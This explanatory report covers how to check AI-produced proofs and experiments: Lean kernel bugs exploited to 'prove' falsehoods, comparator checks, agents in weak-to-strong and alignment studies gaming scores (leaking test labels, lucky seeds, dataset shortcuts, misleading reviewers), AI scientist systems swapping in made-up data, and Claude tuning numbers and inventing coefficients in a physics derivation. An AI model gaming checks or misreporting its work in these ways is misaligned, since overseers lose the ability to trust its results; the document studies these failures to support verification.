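The Collatz bug was the second that month. Patrick Hulin had already found a soundness bug in the kernel with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1 (2026), released on July 22. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof. Hulin's bug allowed such a program to make the kernel accept a bad proof if both ran in the same process and so shared memory. According to the release notes, a malicious program in that position already had cruder ways to get one accepted.

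In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more bugs that made it possible to prove "False". Nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from one of the bugs, and another bug didn't affect nanoda. Nanoda accepted the false proof based on the third, but the developers say in the notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026) that they believe lean4lean didn't have that bug. Checking proofs with several kernels would therefore probably have exposed exploits of all three bugs, even though none of these kernels is known to be immune to every bug found that summer.

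Triggering any of the three bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they don't cast doubt on proofs that mathematicians write themselves. The developers also added checks that make the kernel harder to exploit. For example, the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) describe a new pass in which the kernel rechecks some of the rules it generates.

A false proof can also exploit something outside the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its researchers had been testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. The proof was a few lines long, and Lean's editor showed its usual blue check marks beside the theorem.

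For long calculations, Lean can optionally run compiled code and accept the answer without having the kernel repeat the work. One function that extracts part of a text had a logical definition that disagreed with its compiled code on an extreme input. The definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers evaluated the function both ways, concluded that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

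When the researchers printed the proof's list of axioms, it contained the three standard ones and a fourth that recorded the use of compiled code. A reader who looked only at the check marks would have missed the fourth axiom.

A genuine formal proof of the theorem also appeared that month. Buzzard, who had been working on one, announced in *FLT* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model had finished first. The model's proof follows a 1995 account of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Trail of Bits gives its length as 13 million lines of Lean. The axiom list would have distinguished the sound proof from the unsound one, but length does not.

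### How to check a proof from an untrusted source

Lean's documentation recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be malicious. Like the tools that Rute describes, it needs a challenge file with the proof left blank, written by someone the reader trusts. The file should use only trusted libraries, such as Mathlib. The file's writer also lists the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.

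Lean's *Comparator* describes what the tool then does:

1. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what any program inside the submission can do to the computer.
2. It exports the proof as plain data.
3. It compares the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, with the challenge file.
4. It rejects the proof if it relies on an axiom that isn't on the list.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned this on, through nanoda as well.

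Exporting the proof keeps the submitter's programs away from the kernel, which is why Hulin's bug didn't affect comparator. The Collatz bug did affect it, because the exported data still contained the fault. Lean 4.32.2 (2026) fixed the Collatz bug and came with advice to upgrade nanoda as well.

The table shows how each check would have handled the three false proofs. The middle column is for a hypothetical proof that used Hulin's bug.

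| Check | Collatz "disproof" | Hulin's bug | False Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Reading the axiom list | Missed | Unreliable | Caught |
| Comparing the statement with a trusted file | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Comparator with Lean's old kernel only | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Comparator with the old kernel and outdated nanoda | Missed | Caught | Caught |
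| Comparator with the old kernel and current nanoda | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The axiom list is unreliable in the middle column because the malicious program would be running inside Lean when Lean printed the list. Rerunning the same kernel doesn't help with a kernel bug. Brossard used the Collatz bug to build a demonstration that "proves" 0 = 1, and the demonstration also passed a tool that replays finished proofs through the official kernel.

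Comparing statements would have caught none of these three, because a kernel bug can let an invalid proof pass even when the theorem is stated correctly. The comparison is still essential for catching submissions that redefine addition or give a famous theorem's name to a weaker result.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the user hasn't already compiled the submission on the same machine, because code in the submission could have altered the challenge file. Someone who opens the proof in an editor to see whether it works before running comparator has broken that condition.

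A challenge that leaves a definition blank, as well as the proof, is open to another exploit. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a blank for the answer and requiring a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a submission can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and correctly prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, of any answer that fills in a definition.

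A reader who doesn't use Lean can look for a public record of these checks. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) announced a registry of Lean-verified results that publishes each theorem's exact statement, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to ship comparator with Lean and add a single command that rechecks a proof with every kernel in the package. Until those checks are routine, "verified in Lean" may mean only that the author's own copy of Lean accepted the file. A more useful report names the statement file, the axioms, the kernels and their versions.

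### How mathematicians checked the major results of 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis received the most thorough check of this kind. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

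Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about a Lean proof: whether the formal statement means the right thing, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a kernel bug. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches these questions to the checks that followed. The answers appeared the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

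Experts in number theory and Lean had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before this proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two separate tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

For the last question, the communities ran the exported proof through several kernels. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. This protects much better than adding another ordinary kernel, because it covers bugs that nobody has found yet. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, adds that nanoda and lean4lean also accepted the proof, and that it uses only the three standard axioms. Some of the proof's code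 skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The Collatz exploit had also bypassed those checks, so using several kernels was particularly important here.

Volunteers also derived Robin's inequality, which states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than c × n × ln(ln n), where c is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,900. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean proof of that connection, and the result passed a full comparator run. This is useful evidence about the formal statement because a reader can understand Robin's inequality without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

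The kernels' checks established that the hypothesis is true, but didn't explain why. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument, and that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages.

Other results from the year also have Lean proofs. OpenAI formalised its Navier–Stokes result in full, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes. In November the company proved that about n × √(log n) operations are both sufficient and necessary to compute the Fourier transform of n inputs in the standard linear-circuit model. Maier describes the Lean proof in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. A formal proof is especially valuable for the claim that fewer operations won't suffice, because tests can show that a fast algorithm works on particular inputs but not that a faster one doesn't exist.

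Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, needed two kinds of check. The company published four papers on November 30, and The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* reports that their proofs were machine-checked in Lean. The main theorem gives a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Lean could confirm the theorem, but cryptographers had to judge whether it endangered the encryption people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* concluded that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

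Mathematicians checked the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture by reading it. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ > 0. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for one fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine of them, including Sawin, Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, signed a 19-page companion paper.

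This is also a counterexample, but nobody could have checked it by substitution, as they could the Jacobian map. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, and counting the pairs in one arrangement would not show the growth rate. The claim covers arrangements of unlimited size, so the mathematicians had to follow the argument.

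## Check an experiment that an AI agent ran and graded

Most claims in empirical science rest on experiments rather than proofs. If an AI agent reports that a new training method works, it may have chosen the data, written the code and picked which runs to report. In April 2026 Anthropic published an unusually well-documented case. Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety scored more than four times as high as two human researchers, but they also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

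### The weak-to-strong experiment

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong AI model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was an open Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was an open Qwen model with 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to learn which of two chat responses was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student had no access to the correct labels.

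The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 an accuracy of 79.4%.

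Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The researchers tuned published methods, whereas the agents could invent their own. The agents could also send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. The agents' 0.97 was therefore measured on data that had already guided their choices.

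### Four exploits that the researchers had not predicted

As a precaution, the researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces. They also balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty in the coding data, so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. The agents still found four kinds of exploit, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Some agents used shortcuts in the datasets. In a mathematics task, the student had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer every time. In a coding task, an agent worked out how to group the solutions by the language model that wrote them and which groups contained more correct solutions.

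Agents also picked random seeds that happened to give good scores. A seed sets the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

The scores revealed test labels. If two submissions differ in a single prediction, the one with the higher PGR has that item right. The agents used this method on the five items they were least sure of. With 1,000 test items and a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, for example, correcting one prediction raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, which shows up in a score with three decimals. Five labels could then add at most 0.025 to the PGR, but an agent with unlimited submissions could recover all 1,000. Limiting submissions stopped the exploits only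 when the cap was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

The researchers wanted to know how a student can learn from an unreliable teacher when nobody can check the answers directly. On the coding task, agents wrote tests for the solutions and ran them to see which worked. This is a sensible way to check code and may well have produced correct labels, but it solves an easier problem because running the code checks the answers directly.

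Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The team also ran the main search on the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and coding for later tests. A known exploit therefore probably doesn't explain the 0.97. Even so, picking the best of many honest attempts can inflate the score.

### How much luck can add to a score

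Suppose an agent makes 100 training runs and every resulting model has a true accuracy of 70%. On a test with 1,000 items, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best run will therefore score about 73.6%, which is about 3.6 points too high, even though all the models are equally good. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, this error adds 0.18 to the PGR.

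| Number of runs | Expected inflation with 1,000 test items | With 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |

These figures assume that the runs' errors are independent. Models tested on the same items share some error, because an unusually easy set of items raises all their scores. If half the variance is shared, the inflation for 100 runs on 1,000 items falls from 3.6 points to 2.6. A larger test also reduces the inflation, but running more seeds increases it unless the agent reports their average.

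Choosing among programs has a similar effect. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write several programs for each of four ideas on 18 classification tasks. The researchers picked the idea with the best average on development data, kept its highest-scoring program, and tested that program on separate data. They also tested 12 new programs implementing the same idea.

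With agents on a tight budget, the kept program beat the baseline by 0.48 points and the new programs by 0.10. With agents that had more freedom, it beat them by 0.80 and 0.35 points. The kept programs did better on separate data, so their advantage wasn't only luck on the development test. Some of it came from details of the code that were not part of the idea. But the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On the median task, the kept program's advantage was only 0.02 to 0.03 points.

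Someone who wants to use an agent's program can test it directly, but building on the idea behind it requires seeing that idea work in code written from scratch.

### Whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding. They adjusted the settings for each dataset but did not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

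These results are encouraging for the best method, because neither any test labels it might have recovered from the chat data nor a seed that happened to suit the chat test would have helped it on mathematics.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team tried only one method and one simple way of applying it, so The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* goes too far in saying the results "vanished in production". The method may not have been the best one, either. Anthropic's announcement calls it the most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method whose PGR on the chat data was 0.78.

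The way that method works suggests why it failed. It asks the untrained student which response is better and combines the answer with the teacher's label, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher picks response A and is right 70% of the time, while the student gives response B an 80% chance of being better. The combined probability that B is better is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so the method changes the label to B. If the student had given B only a 52% chance, the combined probability would be 32% and the teacher's label would stand. On Anthropic's production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct the labels in a useful way. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model for its preferences would have helped.

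Nothing in this failure suggests cheating. The method used only the teacher's labels and the student's own guesses, as the problem allowed, but it needed a student with clear preferences. Cheating and ordinary failure to generalise can both make a score collapse on new data, so a reader needs other evidence to tell them apart. The table shows what one would usually expect in each case.

| Source of the high score | New random seeds | New items of the same kind | A different dataset |
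|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky seed | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| Recovered test labels | Holds | Drops | Drops |
| Shortcut in the dataset | Holds | Holds | Usually drops |
| Sound method that suits few datasets | Holds | Holds | Often drops |

Test scores alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a sound but narrow method. Someone has to read the code and check whether it uses information that the task was supposed to exclude.

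New items also need to differ more than the researchers first expected. Their test data already included harder or less familiar problems than the training data, such as questions from a well-known mathematics competition, but the shortcuts worked on those too. If the most common answer is usually right for ordinary problems, it may also be right for competition problems. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

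### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment with better safeguards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and for most of the behaviours the agents tried at least 150 methods.

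This time the agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test items, so they could no longer learn a label by flipping one prediction at a time. Before each run, the agent had to describe its method in writing. The system then froze the description so that the agent could not invent a rationale to fit the result. A separate AI monitor read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

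On each of three to five benchmarks, a method closed some share of the distance to a perfect result. Its score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 20%, 50% and 80% of the distance on three benchmarks scores 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

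Chen and colleagues had withheld one further benchmark for each failure, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The methods also still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers had used the withheld benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were no longer independent of the choice. Their last test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns, and they did not use Petri scores to select any methods. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

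Using several benchmarks made a large difference. When agents optimised for only one test of prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions to take over a model, their best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that test but 2.0% and −11.9% on two related tests. In a similar experiment with HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the distance, while methods that passed a check for excessive refusals closed only 28.6%. An agent that could see only the HarmBench score would have had good reason to choose the methods that caused excessive refusals.

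Ranking higher on the leaderboard brought little or no extra safety in the Petri audit, which scores models from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4 and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the winning method did slightly better, scoring 2.1 against 2.5.

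The check for lost abilities was also weak. The researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and a score near 75%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the two separate only after a drop of about 12 points. Chen and colleagues give a similar threshold of 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some runs shared a baseline measurement, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic nevertheless announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

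The comparison with people also needs care. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. But the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' figures was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. For deception, Anthropic's headline comparison is 85% for the agents against 20% for people. The 20% is the average of six human proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of them. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable.

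An AI monitor that read the transcripts afterwards found cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601, or 2.4%. Agents resubmitted an unchanged method in 26 cases, hoping to get a better score by chance. They built training data that imitated a benchmark's format in ten cases and tried to mislead the reviewer in eight. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

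Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study covers only failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure, and it did not test whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks.

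The researchers ran one trial on a stronger model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. But it had been optimising for that score, so unlike the earlier audits, the 65% is not an independent test.

### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

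An experiment can also go wrong because of how an AI agent chooses its data and reports its results, even if it never attacks the scoring service. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write the paper. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, the systems could not have memorised answers from the internet.

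They first tested whether the systems preferred easy benchmarks. Each system could choose from 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed in shuffled order with the difficulty hidden. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy ones, but in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly when it had no other information. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

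To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which limits a legitimate method to an accuracy of about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. They found no such training in 20 runs of each system. Five runs of The AI Scientist v2 still exceeded the limit, three of them with 100%, because the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. The change was often missing from the finished papers, so a reader would have thought the score came from the original benchmark.

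Luo and colleagues found no sign that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 deliberately reported whichever metric looked better. They gave each system two equally valid metrics and arranged for one to show a lower error than the other. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but sometimes substituted a measure of its own.

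The clearest problem was that both systems used test scores to decide which experiment to develop or report, although neither had trained a model on the test data. Each system has a component that compares several finished experiments and picks one. Luo and colleagues gave this component five candidates, then swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A component that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidate as before. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 82.0% of trials before the swap and 31.5% after it, while its choice of the candidate with the worst training and validation results rose from none to 49.0%. Agent Laboratory's choice of the candidate with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

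These faults are hard to find in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could detect each fault in a set of projects, half of which contained it. With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because code shows directly which data a program used for training.

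With the logs and code, the auditor was 74% accurate. It caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones, so its false alarms would outnumber its correct flags if fewer than about a quarter of papers had a fault. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The two systems date from 2025, so newer ones may have different faults, but the advantage of seeing the logs and code does not depend on a particular model.

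### The order of checks

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A result that fails an early one may not need the rest.

1. Rerun the experiment. Someone other than the agent should run the code from a clean start, with several new seeds chosen in advance, and report the average. This exposes invented numbers and lucky runs. If the claim is about an idea and not a particular program, a second person or agent should also implement it from the written description, without seeing the original code.

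2. Trace the data. Find out where each test item came from, whether a related item was in the training data, and what information about the labels reached the agent, including through scores. Exact matching is not enough. In one task that Prasad and colleagues designed, test items had near-copies in the training data with identical answers but slightly different features, and agents exploited these in 72.5% of runs. Measuring the distance from each test item to its nearest training item would reveal such copies. Asking the agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference to how often they cheated.

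3. Count the attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that allow selective reporting, including the model version, the seed, the metric, the rule for excluding runs, and pilot studies that never reach the paper. They multiply quickly: three model versions, four metrics and five exclusion rules already give 60 possible analyses. Agents sometimes suggest p-hacking themselves. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), which covers commercial tests of product changes, an agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. A full log can also clear an agent of suspicion. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* read the raw model calls and all the code, and found that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

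4. Test on entirely new data. The data should come from a different source, the agent should never have received a score on it, and the tester should use it only once. A small drop is normal. In the coin-flip task from the study by Prasad and colleagues, the median drop in accuracy between the public test and the held-out data was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.5 points for the others. The AI judges could see both scores, so this is not independent proof that the gap identifies cheating, but it gives an idea of the sizes involved.

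5. Repeat the experiment at another scale, with a larger model or under the conditions in which people would use the method. This comes last because it costs the most and because a failure is the hardest to interpret. If the result has passed the other checks, a failure here usually narrows the claim instead of refuting it. The weak-to-strong agents found a method that worked very well for two small Qwen models on chat data and fairly well on two other kinds of data. Nobody has yet shown that any of their methods improves a commercial model.

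## Check a derivation, plot or argument that no program can grade

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. By the end of the third day Claude had written a 20-page draft whose plots agreed with a simulation. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting numbers to produce that agreement. No scoring program existed for the derivation, so he had to test it against results and rules that physicists already trusted.

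### The calculation

When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles whose shape is described by a number called the C-parameter. Three particles can't give a value above 3/4, so the simplest prediction drops suddenly to zero at that value, and the next approximation has an infinite spike just above it. Claude's task was to add up an infinite series of corrections, which turns the spike into a smooth curve.

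The limit of 3/4 comes from the definition

C = 3(ab + bc + ca)

where a, b and c are never negative, add up to 1, and measure how the momentum spreads along three perpendicular directions. Three particles whose momenta cancel always lie in a plane. One of the numbers, say c, is then zero, which leaves C = 3ab. This is largest when a and b are both 1/2, and it then equals 3/4.

Schwartz (2026) describes the project in *Vibe physics*, a guest post on Anthropic's website. The problem was at the level of a second-year graduate student, and Schwartz was confident he could solve it alone. He gave Claude only written instructions and never edited a file. He could paste in work by GPT or Gemini, but he never pasted in his own calculations. Claude, GPT and Gemini drew up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude kept a separate file of notes for each task.

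### What went wrong, and which check exposed it

Schwartz found the first faults by telling Claude to go through its notes file by file and compare them line by line with the draft. This often turned up formulas that didn't match. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been changing parameters until the plots agreed, instead of looking for the mistake that made them disagree.

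A plot is weak evidence if someone can adjust the curve after seeing the data. Suppose a missing factor makes a prediction 10% too low. Multiplying the curve by about 1.1 makes it fit, but the derivation is still wrong and may fail badly elsewhere. A reader should therefore be able to trace every number in the plotted formula to a line in the derivation.

The next fault was in the error estimate. Physicists often estimate the corrections they have left out by varying arbitrary scales in a calculation and seeing how far the answer moves. Schwartz asked for an error band that combined three such variations, called hard, jet and soft. Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. If the hard variation were 4% and the other two were 2% each, for example, the square root of the sum of their squares would give a band of 4.9%.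 Dropping the hard variation would reduce it to 2.8%.

Schwartz doesn't record what revealed that this plot was fake. Plotting the three variations separately and recombining them would show whether one was missing. The omission would be hard to see in the finished plot alone, because the correct version in the published paper looks similar to the fake.

Claude also wrote false verifications, though Schwartz doesn't say when. The full formula contains infinitely many corrections, so expanding it to the first few must reproduce the ordinary calculation. When Schwartz asked Claude to confirm this, it kept producing documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. In one, Claude described the coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" a consistency condition. This is like measuring two angles of a triangle, subtracting them from 180 degrees to get the third, and then reporting that all three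 add up to 180. Comparing the documents with the paper exposed the invented coefficients.

A genuine version of the check can fail. The finished paper, Schwartz (2026), *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, gives an earlier result by Catani and Webber for the spike. With d for the distance above 3/4, and leaving out an overall factor, it is

K ln²d + (B + 2K ln(8/3)) ln d

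where K and B are constants from the theory of the strong nuclear force. The new calculation gives

K ln²c + B ln c, with c = 8d/3

Here c is a rescaled distance, unrelated to the c in the definition. Since ln c = ln d + ln(8/3), the second expression expands to

K ln²d + 2K ln(8/3) ln d + B ln d + a constant

and both logarithmic terms match. The value of K is 17/3, made up of 4/3 for each of two quark jets and 3 for a gluon jet. A derivation that had lost one quark jet would have given 13/3 and failed. The comparison says nothing about the constant, though, and a careful reader would also look up the older formula in the original paper.

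The most serious fault was in the central formula, which splits the prediction into parts for the initial collision, the jets and the low-energy ("soft") particles. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't spot the error right away. It took him hours to confirm where the problem was. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and corrected the results that depended on it.

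Claude also found an error in the soft part when it rederived the result from first principles. According to the draft, a soft particle raises C in proportion to its energy. In the new derivation, the change depends on the square of the particle's momentum out of the plane. A quick check against the definition of C confirms that the draft was wrong. If the extra particle stays in the plane, one of the three numbers is still zero, so C can't rise above 3/4 however much energy the particle has.

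Claude didn't know which other checks to run, so Schwartz named the standard ones. One of them uses an arbitrary scale, μ, which appears in each part of the formula but can't affect a real measurement, so the parts' dependence on μ must cancel. If the parts contributed 5 ln μ, −8 ln μ and 3 ln μ, the total would be zero, but if the middle one were −7 ln μ, a leftover ln μ would show that there was a mistake. Every check of this kind found bugs in the equations or the code. Each took Claude about five minutes, compared with perhaps two weeks for a student who had to learn the method.

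A formula copied whole from another problem can still pass the test with μ, because its parts were consistent with one another in the original problem. The test therefore has to be combined with a derivation showing that the formula applies to the new problem.

The paper came out in January 2026 after more than 110 drafts. It contains a new factorization theorem, the kind of formula Claude had first got wrong, and Schwartz takes full responsibility for its content. The work took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would have taken three to five months alone or one to two years with a student. That speed depended on a supervisor who could have done the calculation without help. A reader who could judge only how the plots looked would have had no reason to reject the fake one.

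### How much agreement between models is worth

Schwartz had Claude write out each calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, then asked GPT and Gemini to check it. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Agreement among all three was a good sign that a step was correct.

Even so, Schwartz found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard recipe for removing infinities from a calculation, and a stray log(4π) remained. Because the models all failed in the same way, asking a fourth might not have helped.

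Asking the same model to check again helps up to a point. Claude tended to stop looking once it had found one error, so Schwartz repeated the request until it found no more. At one stage it found no more errors even though the central formula was still wrong. If Schwartz pressed too hard on a question, Claude eventually gave whatever answer he seemed to want.

Other physicists have checked AI-assisted work by hand. In a case described by Harvard Gazette (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The four physicists involved then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations and writing the paper.

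Newer systems need less guidance. In autumn 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Science platform on an open calculation that a physics blogger had posed as a challenge, for about $1,000. The blogger writes in *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You* that the result was "particularly easy to verify". Another group reached most of the same result around the same time with much less help from AI. A separate calculation that reaches the same answer is stronger support than another model's approval of the first calculation, because a separate group is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

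### Agents that ignore their own evidence

An argument can also go wrong when an agent runs a good test and then ignores the result. A team in Germany and India studied this problem in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). Science News covered the research in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution or work out a hidden electrical circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers tested each model with two scaffolds, which are the software that connects a model to its tools.

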